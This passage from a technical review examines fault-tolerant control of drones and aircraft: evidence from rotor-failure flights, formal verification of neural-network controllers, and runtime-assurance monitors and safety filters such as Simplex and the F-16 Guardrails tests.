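| Active, fast detection | 0.02 s | 0 m | 0 m |

The first two methods both count as crashes, but the passive controller would have succeeded with another 30 centimetres of height, while the slow active one would have needed more than nine metres. Active control was better only because its detector had a special check for take-off. The fast method's own developers designed and ran the comparison, and it covers a single phase of flight.

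The real flights are harder to compare. After losing a rotor, Ke and colleagues' drone overshot by up to 10 metres, while the Nanjing team's strayed by about a third of a metre. But Ke's drone flew outdoors with satellite positioning, and the Nanjing drone had a more precise position estimate and a heavier computer. Ke's passive method has also flown with two and three failed rotors, which the Nanjing team does not attempt.

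The passive method also cannot raise a false alarm. An active controller that wrongly shuts down a healthy rotor makes the quadrotor spin. The Nanjing team found no false alarms in its simulated groups of 20 flights, but zero in 20 is compatible with false alarms in up to 14% of flights.

On this evidence, a passive method seems preferable unless the active method's fault detector is fast and reliable. Ke and colleagues similarly describe the passive controller as a "Plan B" for when fault information is late or wrong. A drone could use the passive controller for the first fraction of a second after a fault, then switch to an active one once the diagnosis is certain. None of the flights described here tested that combination, and the switch itself could fail.

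### Few flights and convenient failures

| Flights | How the failure began | Controller told? | Flights reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and colleagues | Propeller missing from take-off | Yes | A few, indoors and outdoors |
| Sun and colleagues, with cameras | Rotor switched off in flight | Yes | One result per condition |
| Ke and colleagues | Rotors switched off in flight | No | Eight |
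| *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* | Motor jammed or stopped in flight; propeller detached | No | One jam, two stops by software, several with a propeller off |
| O'Connell and colleagues | Motor stopped by a script in flight | No, except in one version | Four failures per case |
| Lee and colleagues | Autopilot gains reduced | No | One result per setting |

These flights are too few to support a failure rate. Ke and colleagues flew twice with a single rotor stopped, and both flights succeeded. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Pooling all eight flights would lower this limit to 31%, but it would treat four different faults as one. Such flights are good evidence that recovery is possible, but they do not show how often it would succeed in service. The papers also do not count the crashes that probably happened during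 development.

These failures are also simpler than most real ones. When a script stops a motor, the propeller and frame stay intact. A blade that breaks in flight first shakes the sensors, and a broken arm changes the drone's shape and balance. The Nanjing team considers such damage harder to diagnose than a motor that stops on command. Van Beers and colleagues' flights with clipped propellers come closer to gradual damage, but they tested a warning sign and did not try to save the drone.

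These tests also included few large aircraft. Apart from the crewed F-15 and the X-36, the heaviest weighed 9.4 kilograms. (An F-16 has flown with a safety filter, but as a test of a runtime monitor.) A heavier multirotor tips over more slowly, which gives the software more time to respond, but its larger propellers take longer to change speed, which uses up some of that time. Tests on a 0.72-kilogram drone can't show which effect would matter more on an aircraft that carries passengers.

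Nearly all of these experiments disabled an actuator. Stopping a rotor is easy and dramatic to watch, but a frozen magnetometer or a slowly drifting gyroscope may cause more confusion in practice. The closest any of these flights came to a sensor failure was the test in dim light, where the camera still worked but its pictures were blurred.

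## What can be proved about a learned controller

A controllability proof shows that some controller could keep a damaged vehicle in the air, but not that a particular trained network would do so. Flights and simulations can't prove this either, because they cover only some of the states the vehicle might be in. A proof about the network has to cover every state within stated limits.

Stability can be easy to prove for a conventional controller. The balancing loop is stable above two thirds of its normal actuator effectiveness, and the short formula behind that limit covers every starting state. A neural network has no such formula. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. While the same neurons stay active, the network is a linear controller, but each pattern of active neurons gives a different one. Three layers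 of 64 neurons have up to 2^192 patterns, a number with 58 digits. Most of these patterns never occur, but finding out which ones do is hard. Even if each linear controller were stable on its own, switching between them could make the vehicle unstable.

Training data contain few examples of rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 hours of recorded flight contain no example of it. A learned controller that responds well in one state may also respond badly in a neighbouring one. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known finding that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a successfully trained network misclassify it.

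### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead of one state at a time. The software passes the set through the network to find every command the network could output, then passes the states and commands through a model of the vehicle to find every possible next state. It repeats this for each control step. If none of the resulting sets touches an unsafe state, the modelled vehicle cannot reach one from the starting set during the period analysed. Because the calculated sets may be larger than the true ones but never smaller, the analysis won't pass an unsafe controller, though it may fail to prove that a safe one is safe.

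Suppose a vehicle's state x is its distance from a planned path, somewhere between −1 and 1 metre. The controller commands u = −2x, and the vehicle responds according to

next x = x + 0.5 × η × u

where η is the actuator's effectiveness, which may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Substituting the command into this equation gives (1 − η)x. Since 1 − η is at most 0.5, the next state always lies within ±0.5. The vehicle at least halves its error at every step, even with a weakened actuator.

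The simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives a much wider range because it stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −2 and 2, and 0.5ηu lies between −1 and 1. Adding the ranges of x and 0.5ηu gives ±2. The state could reach 2 only if x = 1 and u = 2 at the same time, but the controller commands −2 when x = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this link, so its range doubles at each step. After ten steps the range is ±1,024, while the true state is within ±0.001.

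### Keeping the link, and what it costs

Better tools keep x in the calculation as a symbol. They can write the effectiveness as η = 0.75 + 0.25e, where e lies between −1 and 1. The next state then becomes

0.25x − 0.25 × e × x

The product e × x is not linear, so the tool replaces it with a new unknown, w, which lies between −1 and 1 and is no longer linked to x. The expression 0.25x − 0.25w lies within ±0.5, which is the true range. A set in this form is called a zonotope. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone flight control, defines a zonotope as a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Computers handle zonotopes efficiently, but the study's method needs a linear approximation of the drone's motion, and each further approximation adds another unknown.

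A real network also needs an approximation for every neuron that might be either active or inactive. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the example's command exactly:

u = 2 × ReLU(−x) − 2 × ReLU(x)

For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Using such lines for both neurons shows only that u is within 1 of −2x, which widens the computed range of the next state from ±0.5 to ±1. This is no smaller than the starting range, so the tool can no longer prove that the error shrinks.

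The tool can solve this by splitting the starting set at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always inactive and the second always active, so no approximation is needed and u is exactly −2x. For x between −1 and 0, the neurons swap roles and u is again exactly −2x. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading tool that combines linear bounds with splitting. It splits any part of the set for which the bounds are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. Methods that give the exact equations to a general-purpose solver make less use of such hardware and typically handle larger systems poorly.

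Splitting soon requires too much computation, however. Halving the range of each of a drone's 12 state variables gives 4,096 parts, and dividing each range into ten gives a trillion. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case.

### Large networks alone, small networks in a loop

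*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between checking a trained network alone and checking it as the controller of a modelled vehicle. Each task has a yearly competition.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the competition for networks alone in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another set of problems used ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Some of these properties originally took days to check, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

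*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which ran all tools on hardware of equal cost. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample to meet the original limits exactly before it could overrule another tool's proof.

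The systems in the closed-loop competition were far smaller. Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools attempted 12 problems, whose networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones, some of them faster. The table shows results for three of the tools on the same computer.

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
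|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 2.9 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 6.9 min | Proved in 2.2 min | Not proved |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
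| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

In the quadrotor problem, a network with three layers of 64 neurons sets the thrust and two torques every 0.1 seconds. Along each axis, the drone starts within 0.4 metres of a given point, at a speed of up to 0.4 metres per second. It has to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there. CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 parts to prove that it does. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower.

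This result is impressive for a 12-variable nonlinear model, but it has little bearing on a damaged drone. The modeled drone starts level and not rotating, whereas one that has just lost a propeller is already tipping over. The equations also use total thrust and torque instead of modeling each rotor, so they can't represent the failure of one rotor.

Real drones also update their commands much more often. At Parrot's rate of 200 updates a second, five seconds of flight would take 1,000 steps instead of 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps loosen the bounds. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, with an update every 0.02 seconds, CORA succeeded only after each starting range was narrowed to 40% of its original width.

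Assumptions about timing can reverse the result. Three tools proved that a network could control a single pendulum by updating its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the network as responding continuously and found that the same controller violated its specification.

None of the 12 problems includes a weakened actuator or a faulty sensor. The closest is an error of at most 0.0001 in a small vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an extra state variable that has an uncertain starting value and never changes, and a tool could treat actuator effectiveness the same way. For a quadrotor with a model of each rotor, this would add four variables, and splitting each of their ranges in half would multiply the number of parts by 16. That seems feasible for mild faults over short periods, but the competition provides no evidence either way.

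Other research uses systems of similar size. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calculates reachable sets for a six-variable quadrotor model that has to avoid two spherical obstacles. The neural network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and the calculation covers one second of flight.

### Certificates that cover all later times

A reachability proof covers only the period analysed, but a proof based on a Lyapunov function can cover all later times too. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If V decreases at every step, the vehicle approaches the target.

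For the vehicle following a path, V = x² works. Its next value is (1 − η)²x², which is at most a quarter of its current value when η is between 0.5 and 1. The proof holds even if the effectiveness changes from step to step within that range. V would also decrease at any lower constant effectiveness above zero, though more slowly. With a dead actuator, η is zero and x does not change, so V stays constant and the proof correctly fails.

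If the same vehicle's sensor reads 0.1 metres too high, the controller drives the reading to zero and the vehicle settles 0.1 metres to the negative side of the path. V no longer decreases all the way to zero, but it decreases whenever the vehicle is more than 0.1 metres from the path, so a proof can still guarantee a final error of at most 0.1 metres. No such guarantee is possible if the sensor freezes at 0.5, because the controller then commands −1 forever. A vehicle that was at 0.5 metres when the sensor froze passes −1 metre within four to seven steps.

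A barrier function defines a region that contains no unsafe states and proves that a vehicle inside the region stays there, but not that it approaches a target. For the same vehicle, 1 − x² is a barrier function because it is positive within a metre of the path and the controller keeps it from becoming negative.

For a learned controller, engineers often train a second network to serve as the certificate V. Training only produces a candidate, so a verifier must still check the required inequality throughout a region. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the vehicle model and the certificate into one function and use α,β-CROWN to check its sign. They allow a tiny tolerance because V barely changes near the target and a strict inequality fails at the target itself. If the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can add it to the training data and try again.

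The 2026 competition for networks alone included certificate problems with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another set concerned the stability of a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. A small network that approximates the drone's motion replaced the physical equations, which made verification easier. However, a proof about the network applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

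Some certificates account for faults. Zhang, Niu and colleagues note in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) that earlier learned barrier functions assumed sensors worked correctly. They derive conditions under which a barrier function guarantees safety despite sensor faults and attacks, train a network to meet these conditions, and use it to choose commands. Their safety proof applies only if the trained network meets the conditions, which low training error alone does not establish.

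### Proofs for networks that keep learning

A network that changes during flight needs a different kind of proof, because it no longer matches the network that engineers verified on the ground. Emami and colleagues describe a family of adaptive schemes in which a Lyapunov function covers both the vehicle's tracking error and the network's estimation error, and the learning rule keeps both errors bounded.

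The spacecraft controller of Taheri and colleagues, which adjusts one layer of its network in flight, comes with a proof of this kind. The effectiveness of each actuator appears in the proof as an unknown number. One part of the learning rule moves the weights in the direction that reduces the tracking error, and another steadily pulls them towards zero so that they don't grow without limit. Taheri and colleagues add the squared tracking error to the squared distance between the weights and a set of ideal weights. They show that this total falls whenever it exceeds a certain level, which gives

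tracking error at time t ≤ A × e^(−αt/2) + R

The first term decays, so the error eventually stays close to or below R. But R depends on the ideal weights and on how well the network can approximate the fault, and neither is known in advance. The theorem therefore shows that a bound exists, but not whether it is small enough for the spacecraft's task.

The proof also relies on several assumptions. Every actuator must keep some effectiveness, which excludes a stopped wheel. There must be ideal weights that cancel the fault almost completely. The equations place no limit on the commanded torque, although each simulated wheel could deliver only 0.14 newton-metres. The proof assumes a bound on a leftover term that grows with the square of the weight error. This seems partly circular, since the weight error is one of the quantities the theorem is meant to bound.

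A second theorem shows that a fault estimate lowers R if it is accurate enough. Roughly, the error in the estimated effectiveness, divided by the estimated effectiveness, must be smaller than the actual loss. The estimate of 45% for the wheel with a 75% loss meets this condition, because 0.30 ÷ 0.55 is about 0.55, which is below 0.75. That estimate still made tracking worse, which is consistent with the theorem because R is only an upper limit on the tracking error, and lowering the limit does not guarantee that the error will fall.

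Emami and colleagues note that the basic schemes assume sensors measure every state variable, so a lost sensor requires an additional estimator and further conditions. They also describe controllers that learn without any model of the vehicle, for which researchers have often been unable to give a solid stability proof.

### Correct code and safe behaviour

A proof can also be about the software rather than the vehicle's behaviour. It might show that a program never reads outside its memory, always finishes on time or multiplies its matrices correctly. Knight and Strunk, for example, proved that an aircraft's software changes configuration correctly. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce, because it can write much of the long, machine-checkable argument.

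A learned controller's code, however, determines little of its behaviour. The code multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the weights determine what the vehicle does. Suppose a training error reversed the sign of the example's command, from −2x to +2x. The program would still run correctly, and every proof about the code would remain valid. But the next state would be (1 + η)x, so the vehicle's distance from the path would grow by 50 to 100% at every step.

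Easier code proofs can still help indirectly, because verifiers are programs too and sometimes give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. Most of these came from a single unfinished tool with a late bug. A false claim of proof is harder to catch, because it is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers planted one. Ladner and colleagues therefore suggest, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to output a proof with each positive answer. A small separate program could check that proof, and this checker would be much easier to prove correct than a whole verifier.

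AI also makes verifiers easier to build. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no recorded wrong answers.

Even a perfect verifier can only check whether a given property holds for a given vehicle model. If the model does not represent individual rotors, the proof cannot cover a failed rotor. People still have to decide which faults to include and measure how the damaged vehicle behaves. Code proofs are more directly useful for the conventional software around a neural network, including a monitor that can take control from it.

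## Monitors that switch to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network. While that controller flies or drives the vehicle, a trusted monitor checks the vehicle's state and switches to a simple, verified backup controller before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers then need proofs about the monitor and the backup, but not about the unverified controller. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) traces the concept to work by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin in the early 2000s. Such monitors now have a published industry standard.

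### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order, which is quick to do. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the final result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

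A Simplex monitor checks whether a command would leave the vehicle in a state from which the backup controller can recover, because software often cannot check whether the command is correct. If recovery would still be possible, the monitor allows the command, even a poor one. Otherwise, it switches to the backup. The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover the vehicle, so the monitor must account for its own delay. A vehicle that moves at 10 metres per second and checks its state ten times a second travels a metre between checks.

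Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller was based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software do not corrupt the simple software, that the simple software runs on time, and that it works under every fault in the assumed fault model. The last property is the hardest to establish for a vehicle with broken parts.

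### The smallest safe change

A full handover can be abrupt and may end the mission. A safety filter is gentler, because it changes the command only as much as necessary. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the vehicle's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under a command u, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²

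subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x)

Here u_nom is the command from the unverified controller and α is a positive constant. The left side of the inequality is the rate at which h changes. The inequality allows h to fall quickly far from the edge but prevents it from falling at the edge, so the vehicle cannot cross.

Take a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v, from a distance d, and can brake at up to b = 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/(2b). The command is the acceleration u, and the inequality becomes

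u ≤ b × (αh/v − 1)

The table gives the limit at 10 metres per second with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller already brakes harder than the limit requires, the filter leaves its command unchanged. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the conditions for the guarantee, including a safe starting state, a valid barrier function, an accurate model, consistent timing and actuators that can carry out the corrected command.

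*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares this with two other kinds of filter. One calculates the whole safe set in advance and only looks up a value during operation. The other, a predictive safety filter, needs more computing during operation because it searches at each step for a backup path that ends in a small safe region. The predictive filter may be easier to adapt to a fault, since it could use a new model at the next step, provided its final region is still safe for the damaged vehicle.

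### Brakes that are weaker than the model

The healthy vehicle needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If a fault halves its braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres. A Simplex monitor designed for the healthy vehicle switches to full braking 10 metres from the wall, and the damaged vehicle hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. The safety filter does somewhat better because it starts to brake gently at 20 metres. If the brakes still follow commands up to their new limit, the vehicle hits the wall at about 4 metres per second. Both methods were correctly proved safe, but the proofs assumed fully working brakes.

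Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) acknowledge in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work correctly once physical damage has changed how the vehicle moves.

Diagnosis may not solve the problem either, because weak brakes can be detected only when the vehicle brakes. Until then the residual stays near zero. If the vehicle first brakes hard 10 metres from the wall, the software detects the fault too late for the vehicle to stop before the wall. Testing the brakes briefly when the vehicle is further from the wall would reveal the fault in time.

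Even a healthy vehicle can have less braking ability than a simple barrier function assumes. A quadrotor has to tilt before its thrust can slow it down, and its tilt rate is limited. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (Shi, Wen and Liu, 2026) shows that a barrier function based only on the current state can accept states from which the drone cannot escape in time. The range of wrongly accepted states is wider at higher approach speeds and narrower for drones that can tilt faster. If tilting takes 0.3 seconds, a drone moving at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres before it brakes properly.

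In simulation, a stopping-distance barrier failed in 15% of flights in one scenario where the drone entered this gap and 25% in the other. A version that also accounted for the previous command completed every tested scenario. A weak rotor would slow the tilt, widening the gap, but Shi and colleagues' result concerns the limits of an intact drone.

Sensor faults can disable the monitor in a different way. If the range sensor freezes at 30 metres, the calculated h stays at 20 metres and the filter never intervenes, even as the vehicle drives into the wall. If the learned controller uses the same sensor, it is affected by the same error at the same time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this as a common-cause failure and recommends that developers report which sensors a filter depends on, its maximum delay and the control authority it assumes.

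### Barrier functions on an F-16

The most advanced flight evidence for barrier functions comes from the VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

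A human pilot stood in for the unverified controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails continually predicted what would happen if the aircraft immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The barrier value h was the smallest safety margin along that path, with a further condition that the aircraft must complete the turn. Solving the usual optimisation problem would have required the gradient of h, which is expensive to compute for an aircraft. Guardrails therefore blended two commands:

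command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The constant β sets how early the backup takes effect. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1. Suppose λ is 0.75, the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace, and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. The result is a roll of 2.5 degrees per second away from the airspace.

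In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against both limits, but the aircraft crossed neither, and the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew towards an invisible boundary, and Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to bank across the boundary, without success. Later tests combined this boundary with an altitude floor and a 4 g load limit.

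Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, with minor flaws. The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators behaved in more complex ways than the modeled ones. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup controller. The guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

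Even if the tests count as independent, identical trials, fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. More importantly for fault tolerance, nobody disabled any part of the aircraft. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out wind. The small overshoots show that an error in the actuator model can push even an undamaged aircraft past a limit, and a damaged actuator would probably cause a larger error.

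### Ground-collision avoidance in service

Operational F-16s have for years carried a simpler monitor, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The system is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unverified controller. Singletary and colleagues note that flying an intact aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and that pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness under high g-forces.

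The US Air Force began to field the system in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots. These saves are better evidence of practical value than a short test programme, because the emergencies were real. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of collisions the system should have prevented but did not, and assessing its drawbacks would require the number of needless pull-ups. The saves also provide little evidence about damaged aircraft, because the system guards mainly against a pilot's mistake or incapacity and its pull-up relies on working sensors and control surfaces.

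### Checking the diagnosis as well as the vehicle

A monitor can also check whether a learned diagnosis is trustworthy. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) simulated a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters. Once a second, a neural network received the thruster commands, thruster speeds and commanded heading change. It chose one of 22 classes, which covered normal operation and various thruster faults.

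A second network measured how closely each new case resembled the training examples of each class. The monitor used these measurements to calculate two scores, credibility and confidence. Credibility is high when the case looks typical of the chosen class, and confidence is high when no other class fits well. If the combined score was too low, the monitor rejected the diagnosis.

If the vehicle accepted a diagnosis of a mild fault in a horizontal thruster, it weakened the matching thruster on the other side to restore balance. If the thruster had lost more than half its efficiency, the vehicle switched off both thrusters and continued at lower speed.

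| | Without diagnosis | With diagnosis and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished missions | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Average distance from planned path | 5.75 m | 1.69 m |

The vehicle took 2.4 seconds on average to respond to a fault, but 8.4 seconds for one type. That would be far too slow for a quadrotor with a stopped rotor.

The improvement comes from diagnosis, monitor and reallocation together. Stojcsics and colleagues did not run the missions with diagnosis but no monitor, so the monitor's share is unclear. They report that the monitor raised recall from 84% to 98%, but these figures are hard to compare because they appear to measure different things. The published numbers are consistent if the 98% is the share of correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. In that case, the monitor rejected 12.5% of all diagnoses, and about 5.5% of those it accepted were wrong, compared with 16% without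 the monitor. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the monitor still accepted almost a third of the wrong diagnoses.

When the monitor rejects a diagnosis, the software treats the vehicle as healthy. This avoids needless changes but is risky, because the monitor should reject diagnoses of unfamiliar faults. A vehicle with such a fault then continues as normal unless a separate failsafe brings it to the surface. Slowing down until the diagnosis is clear might be a better response.

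### Updating the safe set

When an outdated model makes a monitor act too late, one remedy is to update the model. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts with a known range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass or actuator strength, and uses an estimator to narrow the range during operation. The filter predicts the backup path from the current estimate and adds a margin for the largest error the estimate could still have.

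For the vehicle near the wall, the initial range for braking might be 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared, so the filter must allow a stopping distance of 20 metres. If a short test shows that the brakes can deliver at least 4.5, the distance falls to 11.1 metres. Daş and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model of a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. They warn that a backup path predicted from an inaccurate model can invalidate the safety guarantee.

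The proof requires a backup controller that works throughout the initial range. It also assumes that the unknown quantities are constant. This assumption suits a drone that takes off with a heavy payload or a worn motor, but if a motor weakens in flight, the old error bound no longer holds. The software would have to detect the change and return to the full range. The estimator in the example also narrows the range only when the vehicle's motion provides information about the unknown quantities, so it can't learn about the brakes if the vehicle never brakes.

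Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, present a controller that does not need informative commands. It keeps a safety buffer that shrinks over time to an arbitrarily small size. The method requires measurements of the full state, and they tested it only in simulation.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* is more cautious. It switches to the backup when the vehicle's motion departs from its model by more than a threshold, even if the vehicle is still well inside the safe set. The backup compensates for the change in how the vehicle moves and keeps it within a known distance of an ideal model's path, so engineers can calculate a safe set that allows for this distance. However, they must know in advance how large the change can be, and the proof explicitly excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it covers a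 cart with damaged, high-friction wheels but not one that has lost half its braking force.

Updating also cannot prevent every collision, however good the estimate is. Suppose the brakes weaken when the vehicle is 15 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. The correct value of h drops from +5 metres to −5 metres, so the vehicle cannot stop in time even with an instant, perfect diagnosis. It would have had to be moving more slowly before the fault occurred.

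Designers must therefore decide in advance which faults to allow for. To allow for halved braking force at all times, the vehicle's speed limit at 10 metres from the wall would have to drop from 10 to 7.1 metres per second. *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control* (2025) applies a related requirement to planning, that the control problem must remain solvable at each later step despite faults.

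### Sensors the learned controller does not use

A monitor with its own sensors is less likely to fail at the same time as the controller, and it may need only a few. The monitor in the braking example needs only distance and speed, so a simple radar and a wheel-speed sensor could support it while the learned controller steers by camera. But separate sensors provide little protection if the same fog or power fault disables both sets.

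A monitor with several sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) estimates the vehicle's state separately for different sensors and removes conflicting estimates before applying the safety condition. Zhang and colleagues look for a command that is safe under every pattern of sensor faults on a list, but note that such a command may not exist. For example, if one position sensor places a drone beside the left wall of a corridor and another places it beside the right wall, the command would have to move the drone right and left at the same time.

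*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a suitable barrier function keeps the vehicle in the original safe set if state uncertainty causes a small enough error in the command. For larger errors, it guarantees only that the vehicle stays in an enlarged set, so the vehicle could still hit a wall that lies inside that set.

### The price of stepping in too often

Wider margins prevent some accidents but also cause more interventions. Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) note in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* that filters built for the worst case often keep a vehicle far from the edge of its safe set, and may leave no command that satisfies the constraint. Their filter can work without a known limit on the disturbance, because its safety term grows without bound near the edge. But the proof also allows the command to grow without bound, and weak brakes can't carry out arbitrarily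 large commands.

The harm from a needless intervention depends on the backup. On the VISTA, such an intervention briefly reduced the pilot's control. For a delivery drone whose backup is an immediate landing, it ends the flight, perhaps somewhere unsafe. Suppose the learned controller alone would crash the drone once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor prevents every such crash but also forces a needless landing every 10 hours. There are then 100 needless landings for each crash prevented. If 1% of these landings destroy the drone, they destroy as many drones as the monitor saves.

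Designers can avoid some of these drawbacks. *Physical AI* calls for rules on when to return control, so that the vehicle does not switch back and forth. The monitor near the wall might take over when h reaches zero and return control only once h exceeds 3 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a filter for linear systems that lets designers adjust how gradually it intervenes and can guide a vehicle back into the safe set after it has left.

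### A damaged backup

The backup controls the same vehicle as the controller it replaces, often through the same actuators. The VISTA's level turn requires working roll and pitch control. On a quadrotor with a failed rotor, a backup that relies on all four rotors to hold position and heading would fail, as the learned controller would.

The vehicle could instead store a different backup controller for each fault. One could be Al Lawati and Akhtar's three-rotor controller, which keeps a quadrotor on its path after one rotor fails. A Simplex monitor would also need the set of states from which this controller can recover, and Al Lawati and Akhtar do not calculate the size of that set. The software would have to identify the failed rotor before choosing the backup.

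*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) considers Simplex systems with several candidate backups and constructs their safe regions to suit current conditions. According to the paper, a safety prediction made during operation is useless unless it finishes within the control period, which can be as short as 5 milliseconds on a quadrotor.

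With a single passive backup, the vehicle would not need to diagnose the fault. Ke, Cai and Quan's controller seems a natural candidate, but its eight test flights are not enough to determine which states it can recover from.

Clark and colleagues say that a monitor's boundary must account for all known failure modes. If the backup must work without diagnosing the failure, each added failure mode can only shrink the set of states that are safe under all of them. If no controller can survive one of the failures, the set is empty and the monitor would never allow takeoff. Designers then have to leave that failure out or add a backup that does not rely on the damaged part, such as a parachute.

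## Service records and accident investigations

In experiments, researchers choose which part fails and when. Records of unplanned failures in service show which faults matter in practice, but only if someone noticed and reported each failure and logged the operating hours between failures.

### Ground robots that failed every few hours

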